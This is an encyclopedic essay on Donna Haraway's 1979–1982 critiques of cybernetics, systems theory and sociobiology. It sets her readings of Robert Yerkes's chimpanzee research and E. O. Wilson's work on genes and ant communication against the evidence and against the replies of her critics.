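# Donna Haraway's Critiques of Cybernetics, Systems Theory and Sociobiology, 1979–1982

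## Haraway's early essays and the sciences they criticised

Donna Haraway (born 1944) is an American historian of science and feminist theorist, best known for "A Manifesto for Cyborgs" (1985). In essays about biology written in the years before the manifesto, she argued that biologists before the Second World War had mostly described an animal as an organism, a body whose parts cooperate under the direction of a nervous system. After the war, she argued, they came to describe it as a machine for passing signals and controlling behaviour, a model she called communications engineering. She held that this model came from military planning and business management, and that biologists adopted the aims of those fields along with their vocabulary. Her two main examples were Robert Yerkes, a psychologist who ran a chimpanzee laboratory between the wars, and E. O. Wilson, an expert on ants who published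 *Sociobiology* in 1975.

Haraway trained as a biologist, taking a first degree in zoology at Colorado College and a doctorate at Yale under the ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson. *Edges and Ecotones*, an oral history of her years at the University of California, Santa Cruz, describes the Yale doctorate as an arrangement between the departments of biology, philosophy, and the history of science and medicine. Her first book, *Crystals, Fabrics, and Fields* (1976), was about the metaphors that twentieth-century embryologists used for developing organisms. So by 1979, when she was teaching the history of science at Johns Hopkins University, she had already spent years studying the role of metaphor in laboratory science.

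Haraway was already a socialist feminist in the 1970s. In *Simians, Cyborgs, and Women* (1991), she described herself in that decade as "a proper, US socialist-feminist, white, female, hominid biologist". Socialist feminists treat class and male domination as linked, so that neither can be understood or ended alone. She also belonged to Science for the People, an American organisation of left-wing scientists closely tied to the movement against the Vietnam War. In a 2020 interview with Bryant and Wallenberg in *Beyond Critique*, she recalled helping to teach a Yale biology course whose lecturer opposed chemical and biological warfare, and later joining a Marxist-feminist organisation in Baltimore. She said she was "never a key activist" in Science for the People, but she taught from its magazine.

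### Control, systems and bits

Cybernetics, named by the mathematician Norbert Wiener in 1948, is the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Its central idea is feedback, in which a device measures the result of its last action and uses the measurement to correct the next. A thermostat measures the temperature of a room, compares it with a setting, and turns the heater on or off to close the gap. A mammal that shivers when cold and sweats when hot fits the same description. The idea was attractive because it applies to a system whatever the system is made of. In a note to her 1979 essay, Haraway defines cybernetic systems as automated technological devices that regulate themselves from within. Her definition takes the machine as the standard case, and she thought biologists had come to see animals as machines of this kind.

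Systems theory is a broader and vaguer attempt to describe organisms, firms, armies and societies by the same general laws of interacting parts. The encyclopedia article *Systems Theory* traces the idea to a handful of scientists in the 1920s and credits its fullest statement to Ludwig von Bertalanffy, who objected to studying the parts of a thing in isolation. Bertalanffy was a biologist, which slightly complicates any account in which biologists simply received the systems idea from engineers and generals.

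Operations research, the mathematical planning of complex operations, has the plainest military origin. It grew up in the Second World War around the problem of coordinating radar sets with reports of the enemy's position. According to Haraway, the planners studied the human operator and the equipment as a single object. They wanted to know how quickly and reliably the whole chain could turn a radar echo into a decision, and they treated the operator as one link with a speed and an error rate. After the war, corporate and military planners applied the same statistical methods to keeping large organisations stable. For Haraway, the important change was that people measuring a system now cared more about variation across the whole than about the condition of any one individual in it.

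Information, in the technical sense the engineer Claude Shannon gave it in 1948, measures how much a signal reduces uncertainty. Its unit is the bit, which settles a choice between two equally likely options. Picking out one of *N* equally likely options takes log₂ *N* bits. If an insect might fly off in any of 16 equally likely directions, a signal telling it which one to take carries 4 bits. The first bit cuts the 16 directions to 8, the second cuts them to 4, the third to 2, and the fourth leaves one. A signal that only narrowed the 16 directions to 4 would carry 2 bits.

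This arithmetic is the same whatever the message is about, and whether the sender is an ant or a telephone, so biologists can compare the signals of very different animals on one scale. Haraway argued that once biologists adopt such a measure, they begin to treat living things as devices for the "production, transfer, and storage of information", and other ways of describing them disappear from the science.

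### The essays in order

"Animal Sociology and a Natural Economy of the Body Politic", published in two parts in the feminist journal *Signs* in 1978, was the prelude to Haraway's critiques of 1979–1982. It began with the old habit of picturing society as a body and the body as a society. Haraway argued that people use this habit to justify domination as natural and so beyond argument. She also criticised fellow feminists, some for building their social theory entirely apart from the natural sciences and others for agreeing that "nature" was an enemy to be controlled. Both groups, she thought, had left biology to those already in charge of it. The second part turned to studies of monkeys and apes and set out a view of science that she continued to hold: "We both learn about and create nature and ourselves." On this view, fossils and animals are proper objects of investigation, but investigators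 shape what they study with the ideas of their time.

"The Biological Enterprise: Sex, Mind, and Profit from Human Engineering to Sociobiology" followed in *Radical History Review* in 1979. In it, Haraway discussed Yerkes alongside Wilson and compared her method to Marx's reading of the classical economists. Marx took their theories seriously as theories and also read them as a record of the society that produced them.

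Haraway's "In the Beginning Was the Word: The Genesis of Biological Theory", published in *Signs* in 1981, reviewed four books on biology and human nature. One was *The Whisperings Within* (1979) by the zoologist David Barash, whose second chapter opens "In the beginning was the gene." Haraway focused more on how Barash persuaded readers than on whether he was right. She observed that he repeatedly gave sociobiology a pedigree, with Darwin as its father and a line of distinguished sons, and attached an eminent name to nearly every argument. Another book was a collection from a publicly funded symposium on sociobiology, to which the organisers had invited only one woman.

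The other two books were feminist collections, *Genes and Gender* and *Women Look at Biology Looking at Women*, and her discussion of them is the most useful part of the review. Many of the contributors began by exposing bad research on sex differences, then claimed that all scientific facts reflect the values of the people who make them, and then wanted to report true facts of their own. Haraway pointed out that these positions were inconsistent. On her reading, the biologist Ruth Bleier held both that a real science of sex differences was impossible for historical reasons and that such a science had already produced feminist findings. Haraway wanted a feminist science that was truer, and she quoted with approval the psychologist Naomi Weisstein's remark that "evidence became a hero of mine". But she faces the same difficulty, because if the basic concepts of biology are products of capitalism,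 as she says, she needs to explain why her own description of biology is more than a product of socialism.

"The High Cost of Information in Post World War II Evolutionary Biology" is the last essay of the group and, at 35 pages, the longest. It appeared in a double issue of *Philosophical Forum* for 1981–82. *Donna Haraway*, a library bibliography of her work (Novak, 2011), gives its subtitle as "Ergonomics, Semiotics, and the Sociobiology of Communications Systems". Ergonomics is the quantitative study of how work is distributed and how efficiently it is done, and semiotics is the study of signs.

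Haraway revised "The Biological Enterprise", "In the Beginning Was the Word" and both parts of "Animal Sociology" for *Simians, Cyborgs, and Women*, where they make up the first four chapters. She left out "The High Cost of Information". Quotations from the book give the 1991 wording, which may differ from the journal versions. In the book, for example, the notes to the 1979 essay cite works published in 1980, 1983 and 1985.

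### The quarrel over *Sociobiology*

Sociobiology explains social behaviour by natural selection. Most of Wilson's book concerns animals, and its treatment of insects drew on his own research. The controversy was over the parts about humans. Allen, Beckwith and colleagues (1975) noted in *Against "Sociobiology"*, a letter to *The New York Review of Books*, that only the first and last of the book's 27 chapters dealt with people. The sixteen signers, who all worked or studied in the Boston area, included three of Wilson's colleagues at Harvard: the geneticist Richard Lewontin, the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, and the biologist Ruth Hubbard, who later helped to edit the two feminist collections that Haraway reviewed.

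Allen and colleagues argued that the 25 chapters of zoology in Wilson's book lent authority to a last chapter that did not follow from them. They said that Wilson wrote of genes for conformity and spite without evidence that such genes exist, and that he called behaviour adaptive when it suited his account and maladaptive when it did not. Human societies can change within a few generations, much faster than gene frequencies do. To explain this, Wilson proposed a "multiplier effect" by which small genetic changes have large social results, but Allen and colleagues found no basis for it in the book. They also objected to words such as "slavery" and "caste" for the habits of ants, because readers who learn of slavery among insects may come to think it natural among people. Their underlying political charge was that theories of this type had helped to bring about American sterilisation laws and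 the eugenics policies that led to the gas chambers.

Wilson's answer appeared in The New York Review of Books on 11 December 1975. He called the charge about eugenics ugly and totally false, and on several points his case was stronger than his critics'. They had quoted a sentence of his as if it answered a passage on culture by the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky, but in the book it came fourteen lines later and concerned a smaller, technical point. He had written elsewhere that the slavery of ants probably holds no lesson for human beings. He had also warned in print against the naturalistic fallacy, which infers what ought to be from what is. Yet in the same article as that warning, he guessed that genetic bias would produce a substantial division of labour between the sexes "even in the most free and egalitarian of future societies". *Sociobiology: Laying the Foundation for a Racist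 Synthesis*, an opinion piece in The Harvard Crimson, quoted this forecast. Although the forecast was not a recommendation, it implied a limit to what reformers could expect to achieve, which makes it hard to accept that the subject had no political content at all.

The two sides argued again in 1976. In *Sociobiology: Another Biological Determinism*, Allen, Beckwith and colleagues (1976), now writing as the Sociobiology Study Group of Science for the People, said that Wilson's motives were beside the point and that their concern was how such theories serve to legitimate aggression, competition and male domination. Wilson (1976) replied that the group's politics required human social behaviour to be infinitely malleable. This overstated their position, since the 1975 letter had explicitly allowed for genetic components in human behaviour. The quarrel was still going on in the spring of 1979,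 when "The Biological Enterprise" came out and Salzman (1979), a physicist in the group, was describing its long deliberations over the reception of new books, above all Wilson's *On Human Nature*.

### A different target

Haraway sympathised with these critics but thought they had not taken their criticism far enough. In the first note to the 1979 essay, she thanks the Baltimore members of Science for the People for their help, but says the organisation tended to exempt biology's history and structure from analysis and mainly attacked its illicit extension to politics and society. She set out to examine "the fundamental concepts of the science" first and its application to human beings second.

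Allen and colleagues objected to calling an ant a slave because of what readers would go on to conclude about people, so they would have had much less to complain of in a *Sociobiology* without its first and last chapters. Haraway would have objected to the shortened book nearly as much as to the full one, because she thought the factory and the market had shaped its treatment of the ants before anyone drew a moral from it. She agreed that *On Human Nature* defended the existing order in ways that were "explicitly sexist, racist, and classist", but she placed those defences "on the surface". Underneath, she saw a picture of nature as a field of competing investments under automatic control, which a biologist could hold while disowning every conclusion about human society.

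Haraway had two precedents for criticising the core of a theory. One was the work of the historian of science Robert Young, which she says in her acknowledgements showed her that the subject "could be both political and scholarly without compromise". She cites Young on how Darwin's theory of evolution took in the political economy of his day. The economist Thomas Malthus had argued that population always presses on the food supply, and Darwin, by his own admission, owed to Malthus the idea of a struggle over scarce resources. The economics was therefore part of the theory of natural selection before anyone applied the theory to society. The other precedent was *The Rise of Systems Theory* (1978), in which Robert Lilienfeld traced systems thinking from its successes on technical problems to its failures on complex social ones, and judged it as an ideology. Haraway lists the book among her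 general sources on systems, and cites its fourth chapter for the shift from managing individual employees to designing whole organisations. She took the opposite approach to Lilienfeld's, asking what happened in a science where systems theory worked.

Because of her choice of target, Wilson's defences against the Boston letter, that he drew no political lesson and that "is" does not imply "ought", do not answer Haraway's argument. Her argument does not depend on his having had bad intentions either, and she says outright that she is not accusing Yerkes or Wilson of knowingly building theories to serve capitalism. But her claim is much harder to establish than the letter's. Anyone can check whether Wilson had evidence for a gene for spite, whereas to show that a concept such as information carries the aims of managers into biology, a historian has to trace how the concept got there and then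 show that the aims came with it. Haraway recognised this difficulty when she asked whether the pursuit of control could justify "the labelling of whole scientific structures as capitalist in any deep way". She gave no final answer, and wrote that the links between each science and the economy would seldom be direct or simple and would need detailed study, one science at a time.

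## Yerkes's chimpanzees and Wilson's genes: the 1979 comparison

Haraway began that detailed study in "The Biological Enterprise" itself, comparing Yerkes, a biologist from before the Second World War, with Wilson, one from after it. She asked what each man took an animal to be and what kind of control his science made possible.

### The laboratory as pilot plant

Robert Yerkes (1876–1956) spent his early career in and around Boston testing the mental abilities of animals, from water fleas and dancing mice to an orangutan called Julius. He defined intelligence as the ability to solve problems, so he could set comparable tests for very different species and rank the results. He called three stages in the ascent of intelligence "monkeying", "aping" and "thinking". During the First World War he helped devise the intelligence tests that the US Army gave conscripts, and campaigners for immigration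 restriction later used the scores extensively. Haraway drew attention to the less familiar fact that Yerkes did this work under the army's surgeon general and thought of it as a kind of medicine for society.

Yerkes worked in psychobiology, which modelled the study of mind, sex and behaviour on physiology and medicine. Its practical counterpart was human engineering, the early twentieth-century project of using scientific study to fit people to their places in work and family.

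Yerkes moved to Yale in 1924, where he kept four young chimpanzees in a converted old building. In 1929 the Rockefeller Foundation gave him $500,000 for a permanent program, which included laboratories in New Haven, a breeding colony of 30 to 40 animals at Orange Park in Florida, and field studies of wild primates. Haraway found repeated references to the project's relevance to human social problems in the grant proposals and the foundation's letters. Chimpanzees are expensive to keep, and she thought no other purpose could have justified the cost. Yerkes wrote that he meant to shape the chimpanzee "intelligently to specification" instead of preserving its natural characteristics, and he hoped that success would show that human beings could be remade too. Haraway therefore called the laboratory a pilot plant for human engineering, after the small factories in which manufacturers test a process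 before building it at full size.

### Bananas at the food chute

Haraway's main example is an experiment that Yerkes published in 1939. While testing caged pairs of chimpanzees for another purpose, he had noticed that dominance and the female's sexual cycle seemed to affect which animal came to the food chute. So he set up a competition within four kinds of pair: mates, two mature females, a mature female with an immature one, and two immature females. He sent ten pieces of banana down the chute, one at a time, while an observer recorded which animal took each piece. Then he compared the results with the females' sexual state, which is easy to see because a female chimpanzee's genital skin swells around ovulation.

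Yerkes reported that when the female of a mated pair was at maximum swelling, the male, who normally took the food, let her take it. Yerkes described the male as granting a privilege and the female as taking the banana as if by right. He called this response "right or privilege" and did not think that dominance had reversed.

Yerkes's evidence was thin, since he followed only one case through a complete cycle and reported no tests of statistical significance. Haraway observed that variation "virtually swamped the postulated regularities". In pairs of females, swelling affected the result, but either the dominant or the subordinate animal might offer sexual favours. Even between mates, much seemed to depend on whether the two had been friends beforehand. Yerkes admitted several of these problems but devoted most of the paper to one pair that showed the pattern clearly.

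*Sexual exchange relationships in captive chimpanzees* (Hemelrijk, van Laere and van Hooff, 1992), a later study of a colony at Arnhem zoo in the Netherlands, gives some reason to doubt that the pattern extends beyond caged pairs. Once a week between 1985 and 1989, observers gave the colony about eight branches to eat and noted who fed from whose. Females fed from males' branches no more often when swollen than at other times. Males did groom swollen females more, but they also fought with them more and backed them less often in conflicts. Unlike a piece of banana, a branch can be shared, so the study does not show that Yerkes misreported his pairs. But it weakens the case for using what Hemelrijk and colleagues call "an artificial pair situation" as a model of chimpanzee society, and Yerkes was using it as a model of human society.

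In his 1943 book on the colony, Yerkes described the females at the chute as "favor-currying and priority-seeking" and much given to trickery and sexual allure. The males, he wrote, seemed to be trying to forget that they had given way. He offered this as evidence that male and female chimpanzees differ as definitely in behaviour as in physique, and he doubted that reversing cultural influences could reverse masculinity and femininity. In the 1939 paper, he had proposed that if psychologists could measure dominance reliably in childhood, they might use the result to guide a child's schooling and choice of occupation, and perhaps later to give advice about marriage.

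As early as 1920, Yerkes told a meeting of personnel researchers that the scientific study of workers would replace conflict between labour and capital with cooperation. Employers would measure each person's body, mind and character to find the place that suited them. He said Americans were equal under the law "within limits set by age, sex, and race". In Haraway's paraphrase, equality had become everyone's right to occupy the natural place that science assigned to them. Yerkes did not question the jobs themselves, because he took them to be neutral products of industrial progress.

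The poet Ruth Herschberger, whom Haraway cites, made fun of the chute experiment as early as 1948 in a mock interview with Josie, one of the chimpanzees. *Josie Takes the Stand* (Moore, 1997) summarises the satire as an answer to Yerkes's argument that males are naturally dominant. Haraway's reading of Yerkes was fairer on this point. Yerkes denied that males were mentally superior or dominant by nature. He thought that the sexes had the same drives and that hormones changed only how they expressed them. He wrote that if dominance was inherited independently of sex, men and women should become creative leaders about equally often, and he attributed the shortage of women leaders to culture. He wanted women to have more opportunity than tradition allowed. The National Research Council's committee on sex research, which he chaired for 25 years, was on the whole liberalising.

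Haraway described the logic of Yerkes's work as "management, not repression". Yerkes wanted experts to measure people's drives early and direct them towards useful work and stable marriages. He did not want to stamp out instincts or defend old customs. Anyone who objected to the result would seem badly adjusted and in need of better counselling. Haraway called this way of thinking naturalisation, the presentation of a product of human history as a fact of nature. The division of labour between husbands and wives was such a product, but Yerkes looked for its basis in the behaviour of caged chimpanzees.

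This half of the essay is well documented because Yerkes stated his aims openly in speeches, papers and grant proposals. Haraway may still give too little attention to race. She mentions the racist uses of the army tests but builds her account around sex and management. *Ocular Anthropomorphisms*, a later essay on Yerkes's photographs and writings, instead argues that primatologists built their field on existing racial ideologies, and that Yerkes and his contemporaries "whitened" the chimpanzee and "blackened" the gorilla.

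### Genes as investors

By the mid-1930s Yerkes's programme was in trouble with its patron, the Rockefeller Foundation, whose new head of natural sciences, Warren Weaver, had quite different ideas about the future of biology. Haraway calls Weaver "both an instrument and a sign of much larger forces". She finds two versions of the new biology in books from the 1970s, Wilson's *Sociobiology* and *The Selfish Gene* (1976) by the British zoologist Richard Dawkins.

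Both books deal with the puzzle of altruism, which Wilson defined as self-destructive behaviour performed for the benefit of others. Natural selection ought to eliminate it. A bird that gives an alarm call may draw a hawk to itself, so it should on average leave fewer young than its silent neighbours, and any inherited tendency to call should become rarer.

The biologist W. D. Hamilton published the standard solution in 1964. Relatives carry copies of many of the same genes, so a gene can spread by making its bearer help them. Hamilton therefore replaced an animal's own reproductive success with its inclusive fitness, which adds the animal's effect on the reproduction of its relatives, weighted by how closely related they are. Selection favours a helpful act when

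*rB* > *C*

Here *C* is the number of young the helper gives up, *B* is the number of extra young the relative raises, and *r* is the relatedness of the two animals, which is 0.5 for full siblings and 0.25 for half-siblings.

If an animal gives up one of its own young, and this lets a full sibling raise three more, *rB* is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. This is greater than 1, so selection favours helping. Counting copies of a rare gene that the helper carries gives the same result. Each of the helper's own young has a one in two chance of inheriting the gene, so giving one up loses half a copy on average. Each of the sibling's young has a one in four chance of carrying it, so three more add three quarters of a copy on average. If the animal helped a half-sibling instead, *rB* would be 0.75, and selection would work against helping.

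Dawkins recast this reasoning by treating the gene as the unit that gains or loses, and bodies as "survival machines" that genes build. Haraway saw this as the decisive break with Yerkes, who had started from the whole person and treated families and work groups as larger organisms. The sociobiologists treated both individuals and societies as temporary arrangements through which genes are copied.

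Wilson called sex an antisocial force in evolution, and Hamilton's rule shows why. In a group of identical clones *r* is 1, so selection favors helping whenever the recipient gains more than the helper loses. Sexual reproduction lowers *r* to 0.5 even between full siblings, so their interests diverge. Sociobiologists argued that sex survives because it quickly produces new combinations of genes, some of which may do well if conditions change. Haraway compared this to an investor who diversifies to survive a bad year. The theory of parental investment adds a conflict between the sexes, since whichever sex invests more in each offspring should be choosier about mates. Haraway's deadpan version was that mates must regard each other as "means of capital accumulation not reliably under control".

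She read the whole theory as a description of a market, in which genes are the currency and reproduction is the profit. But genes that could not build bodies would be like hoarded money, so the market also needs factories, and organisms are the factories. Her second table, "Life Science in and for Capitalism and Patriarchy", sorts modern biology under these two headings. In shortened form it runs:

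| | Machine (production) | Market (exchange) |
|---|---|---|
| Main sciences | Physiology, cell and developmental biology, molecular biology | Genetics, population biology, ecology and evolution |
| Central trouble | Obsolescence, defects, noise | Altruism, the "basic scandal" |
| Ethics | Quality control | Keeping contracts, and opportunism |
| Industries that supply the concepts | Electronics | Insurance, consulting, advertising |

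The last row is a checkable historical claim. For the market column, Haraway gives no example of a biologist taking an idea from an insurer or an advertising agency. Her best case of direct borrowing is Wilson's use of industrial ergonomics to study ant castes, but that belongs in the other column.

Haraway thought Wilson's science was probably less tied to open sexism and racism than that of the liberal Yerkes. Yerkes needed masculine and feminine personalities because the adjustment of the individual and of society depended on them. To a sociobiologist, sex roles are strategies that happen to have succeeded, and an engineer could in principle redesign any that had become obsolete. Haraway nevertheless held that sociobiology "requires domination, but is very innovative about its forms". She located its basic sexism in the idea of human control over nature, and noted that Wilson ends *On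 Human Nature* by appealing to Prometheus, who stands for liberation through mastery. This is a weak step in the essay. Many people who want to control malaria have no wish to control women, and Haraway mostly relies on other feminist theorists, cited in a note, to connect the two kinds of control.

### What a likeness proves

The essay's central inference has a similar gap. Haraway calls it a "striking fact" that sociobiology is "structurally like advanced capitalist theories of investment management", but she leaves open whether such a likeness makes a science capitalist in any deep sense.

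A similarity in form between two theories does not show that one caused the other. Investors and animals both have to divide limited resources among uncertain prospects, so people studying the two problems may arrive at similar mathematics independently. Nor does the similarity show that a theory is wrong, even if its form was copied. Mathematicians worked out much of early probability theory to settle questions about gambling, and nobody trusts a drug trial less because of it. Hamilton's rule is a good test case because its terms "cost" and "benefit" sound like bookkeeping, though they stand for numbers of offspring. Anyone who accepts that offspring inherit genes and that some animals leave more offspring than others can derive the inequality under fairly simple assumptions, without mentioning money or property, whether they live in a capitalist or a socialist country.

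Biologists often defend such vocabulary as technical shorthand for the mathematics. Dawkins made a stronger defence in a dispute with the philosopher Mary Midgley, not with Haraway. In *Gene-juggling* (1979), Midgley had protested that "genes cannot be selfish or unselfish, any more than atoms can be jealous". Dawkins (1981) replied in *In Defence of Selfish Genes* that biologists define selfishness and altruism purely by the effects of behaviour on chances of survival. An oak tree that grew fewer leaves than was best for it, and so cast less shade on neighbouring saplings, would count as altruistic. Nor does any animal need to calculate. Large fish let the smaller fish that clean them swim away uneaten, but it is the biologist who works out that this benefits the large fish. Given these definitions, Dawkins said, his account of bodies as machines for preserving genes was "no metaphor" but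 literally true. In *Selfish Genes and Social Darwinism*, Midgley (1983) apologised for losing her temper but kept her basic objections.

The defence works well against critics who think Dawkins credited genes with motives, but it is much weaker against Haraway, who never accused him of that. His definitions take the psychology out of "selfish" but still count every act as a gain or loss on a single scale, which is what she objected to. She also objected that sociobiologists assume separate, competing individuals and then treat cooperation as the thing that needs explaining, a habit she traced back through Darwin to Malthus. But the puzzle of altruism arises wherever heritable differences affect reproduction, regardless of Malthus's influence on Darwin.

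Dawkins also unintentionally gives a reason to distrust Haraway's picture of sociobiology as a single science. He had almost finished *The Selfish Gene* before he saw Wilson's book, and he reports that Wilson found Dawkins's ideas reductionist. He complains that Wilson virtually ignored the evolutionarily stable strategy, a way of behaving that no rival strategy can displace once most of a population has adopted it. Haraway attributes this idea to Wilson and makes it central to her comparison with corporate planning, so her "sociobiology" is partly a composite. The ideas Dawkins and Wilson did share came largely from Hamilton, which explains much of their agreement without appeal to capitalism.

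Haraway had a reply to the charge that she confused a theory's origin with its truth. She wrote that science, like capital, "has been progressive", and that communications sciences, including sociobiology, are "human achievements in interaction with the world". The computer came out of war and the control of labour, but it also embodies real knowledge about how things work. She admitted, as a "disquieting" fact, that sociobiologists had correctly predicted the proportions of castes in insect colonies. On this view, some of scientists' answers are right even though their society influences which questions they ask and which models are available to them.

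I think this is a good reply as far as truth is concerned, though it leaves the question of cause where it was.

 

Her own notes suggest that the economy shapes biology only fairly loosely. She cites the anarchist Peter Kropotkin, who in 1902 made cooperation central to evolution, and the ecologist W. C. Allee, who produced a pacifist version in 1938. Both lived in competitive societies but described nature as unlike them. She also credits Hutchinson, her doctoral supervisor, with bringing out the "non-oppressive potential" of systems thinking in ecology, which implies that systems ideas could serve purposes other than management.

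Kaye (1987), in *Uses and Abuses of Biology*, thought that writers such as Wilson wrongly supposed their views of society followed from objective facts, and that their opponents were wrong to brand all such work "social Darwinism". Kaye was writing about the critics in general. Part of the complaint does not apply to Haraway, since she did not treat sociobiology as a mere pretext for cruelty, but her label for it, "the science of capitalist reproduction", is about as broad as "social Darwinism".

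The primatologist Sarah Hrdy was the hardest case for that label. Her 1977 book on langur monkeys described females as competitors with reproductive strategies of their own, and Harvard University Press advertised this kind of natural history as feminist. In 1979 Haraway scornfully objected that if the sexes were equal only because they competed equally to amass genetic profit, feminism would have about as "market-limited" a justification as anyone could devise. She was more careful later. In a note elsewhere in the 1991 book, she recorded that Hrdy called herself a feminist and regarded women's equality as a fragile political achievement, not a biological inheritance, and that a reviewer in a radical feminist paper had warmly praised Hrdy's next book. Haraway concluded that people's positions on sociobiology did not correspond neatly to their politics. According to ProSocial World (2026),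 many evolutionary and biological anthropologists criticised Haraway's own longer study of the field, *Primate Visions* (1989), while some primatologists used it as a starting point for openly feminist research.

In her 2020 interview with Bryant and Wallenberg, Haraway called sociobiology "a disaster" and an impoverished economic theory "straight out of the history of capitalist economics". She had also linked sociobiology to capitalist economics in her 1979 essay, but there she said that, seen as a market theory, it was "merely an extension and development of the theory of natural selection". By 2020 she was calling it a reduction of Darwinism, which she said had been richer, and complaining that biologists had passed over better resources, including better mathematics. Biologists can debate the later criticism on scientific grounds without first settling how capitalism affects concepts.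 She also told Bryant and Wallenberg that researchers using the explanatory models of sociobiology's heirs had done a lot of good field biology on primates, birds and other animals.

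## Ants and monkeys studied as communications systems

Half of the 1979 essay's account of sociobiology concerned genes as investors, and the other half concerned the bodies and colonies that genes build, which Haraway said Wilson treated as control machines. Her evidence is better for the second half, because Wilson himself wrote about factories, ergonomics and communications engineers. She returned to the subject in "The High Cost of Information" and in *Signs of dominance* (1983), a 91-page study of the primatologist C. R. Carpenter. She then extensively rewrote both as the fifth chapter of *Primate Visions* (1989).

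### Weaver and the war

Haraway's history of the control machine starts with Warren Weaver, a mathematician who took charge of the natural sciences at the Rockefeller Foundation in 1932. Weaver wanted to bring the methods of physics and chemistry into biology, and in 1938 he named the result molecular biology. During the war he directed American research on aiming anti-aircraft guns, including Wiener's attempt to predict aircraft paths, which led to cybernetics. In 1949 he wrote the essay that introduced Shannon's theory of information to general readers.

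Haraway cites Weaver's "Science and Complexity" (1948), which is strong evidence for her argument. Weaver argued that scientists should take on problems in which many parts interact as an organised whole, with examples ranging from the opening of an evening primrose to the price of wheat. He expected help from two wartime developments, the electronic computer and the mixed teams of specialists who had analysed military operations. However, the paper records a patron's hope for biology and is not evidence of what biologists went on to do.

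The dates also fit Haraway's account awkwardly. Yerkes's programme was in trouble by the mid-1930s, before operations research or Shannon's theory existed, so the war may help to explain what replaced psychobiology but not why it lost its funding. Haraway follows the change through four collective volumes, published in 1930, 1942, 1968 and 1978, the last a textbook that Wilson wrote with colleagues. She dates the communications model's victory to the early 1960s, which falls in the 26-year gap between the second and third volumes.

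In *Discovering Ant Language*, Wilson traced his interest to a different starting point. As a graduate student in 1953, he heard the zoologist Konrad Lorenz describe the sign stimulus in a lecture. A sign stimulus is a simple cue that sets off a fixed sequence of actions in an animal, and Lorenz had reached the idea by watching animals. On this account, Wilson got his question from the study of animal behaviour and went to the engineers later for a way to measure the answer.

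### The fire ant's trail

A fire ant that has found food lays a trail of scent on its way home, and its nestmates follow the trail out. Such scents are pheromones, chemicals that one animal releases and another responds to. The quantities are so small that one group of chemists processed 200,000 fire ants to get a quarter of a milligram of the trail substance. In about 1958 Wilson adapted a mathematical technique for measuring how much information ants get from the trail, and compared the trail with the honeybee's waggle dance, in which a returning bee indicates the direction and distance of food by the angle and length of a repeated run.

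An observer records where the recruits go and compares their scatter with the scatter expected without a signal, so the measurement requires no knowledge of what an insect experiences. Recent data on the accuracy of real honeybee dances give 4.5 bits for distance and 2.9 bits for direction. The figure for direction means that the dance narrows the search to about one eighth of the full circle. In his chapter in *Animal Communication* (1968), Wilson reported between 0.1 and 5 bits per second for the fire ant, which he considered fully comparable to the rate of the dance.

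Haraway saw this work as part of a general project to translate all behaviour into bits. The translation does lose things. The number of bits depends on the alternatives the observer starts with, and a flying bee searches a far larger area than a walking ant, so the same number of bits can represent very different achievements. Bits also don't measure how much food reaches the colony, which is what affects its survival. Neither objection depends on a view about capitalism. Shannon himself complained in 1956 that information theory had become a bandwagon.

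J. B. S. Haldane and Helen Spurway had measured insect communication this way before Wilson, drawing on Wiener to estimate the information in the waggle dance in 1954. Their work is awkward for Haraway because Haldane had for years been the best-known communist among British scientists. If he could use the bit to study bees, then using it does not commit a scientist to the aims of managers, although Haraway could fairly answer that what matters is how a whole profession uses it.

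Her case is stronger when she turns to how Wilson reasoned about design. Bossert and Wilson (1963), in *Analysis of Olfactory Communication Among Animals*, worked out how long a chemical signal lasts and how far it reaches. Suppose an ant releases *Q* molecules in a single puff in still air, and other ants respond wherever the concentration is at least *K* molecules per cubic centimetre. The cloud spreads and thins until even its centre falls below *K*. By the standard equation for diffusion, this happens after a time

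*t* = (*Q*/*K*)^(2/3) / (4π*D*)

where *D* measures how fast the substance diffuses. The greatest distance at which the signal works rises with the cube root of *Q*/*K*. So if *Q*/*K* is a thousand times smaller, the signal reaches a tenth as far and fades a hundred times sooner. That suits an alarm, which should bring help to one spot and then stop. A female moth calling for mates needs the opposite, and by releasing a microgram of scent per second, or less, she can attract males from hundreds or even thousands of metres downwind.

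Bossert and Wilson called the puff the "ideal design" for a signal that must fade quickly. In another paper that year, they predicted that most pheromones would have between 5 and 20 carbon atoms. Small molecules come in too few varieties to make distinctive signals. In the simplest family of hydrocarbons, 5 carbons allow 3 arrangements, 10 allow 75, and 20 allow 366,319. Very large molecules take more energy to make and evaporate poorly. In 1968 Wilson reported that the prediction had held up fairly well as chemists identified more pheromones.

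Asking which signal would do a job best resembles an engineer's way of thinking, as Wilson said, although nothing in the diffusion equation comes from telephone companies. He wrote of the senses as if they were "competing in an open marketplace for the privilege of carrying messages", and compared an evolving species to a communications engineer making the best transmitter that the available materials allow. This way of thinking also led biologists to describe signals that might not exist. Bossert calculated in 1967 that an animal could in principle send more than a hundred bits a second, or about twenty English words, by varying the strength and timing of a scent. No animal was known to do this, though Wilson pointed out that nobody had looked for one.

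### Behaviour as tracking

Wilson's *Sociobiology* extends the same approach from signals to behaviour in general. He called social behaviour a device for tracking changes in the environment. Since conditions change at different speeds, a species needs several such devices. Natural selection tracks changes that last for many generations, hormones can track the seasons, learning can track changes within an animal's lifetime, and reflexes deal with the next half-second. Haraway thought this made the argument over nature and nurture look silly, because the only question left was "which level of tracking device one is considering".

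Yerkes explained an animal's behavior by its drives, hormones and brain. Wilson thought these also needed explaining, since they had evolved to help the animal track its environment. Haraway wrote that physiology now came second to "operations research directed at biological tracking devices much more sensitive than radar". The comparison with radar is hers, however, and the passage she quotes from Wilson gives a purely evolutionary reason for this change. Biologists had explained organs by their uses since Darwin, so Wilson could have reached his view without drawing on military planning.

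Wilson differed from Yerkes most clearly on dominance. Yerkes treated it as a trait that a psychologist might measure in a child. Wilson treated it as a property of the whole system, in which an aggressive display is a signal with drawbacks and effects. Haraway argued that an expert who followed Yerkes would try to improve society by counseling the badly adjusted person, while one who followed Wilson would redesign the system and might eliminate aggression if it was no longer useful.

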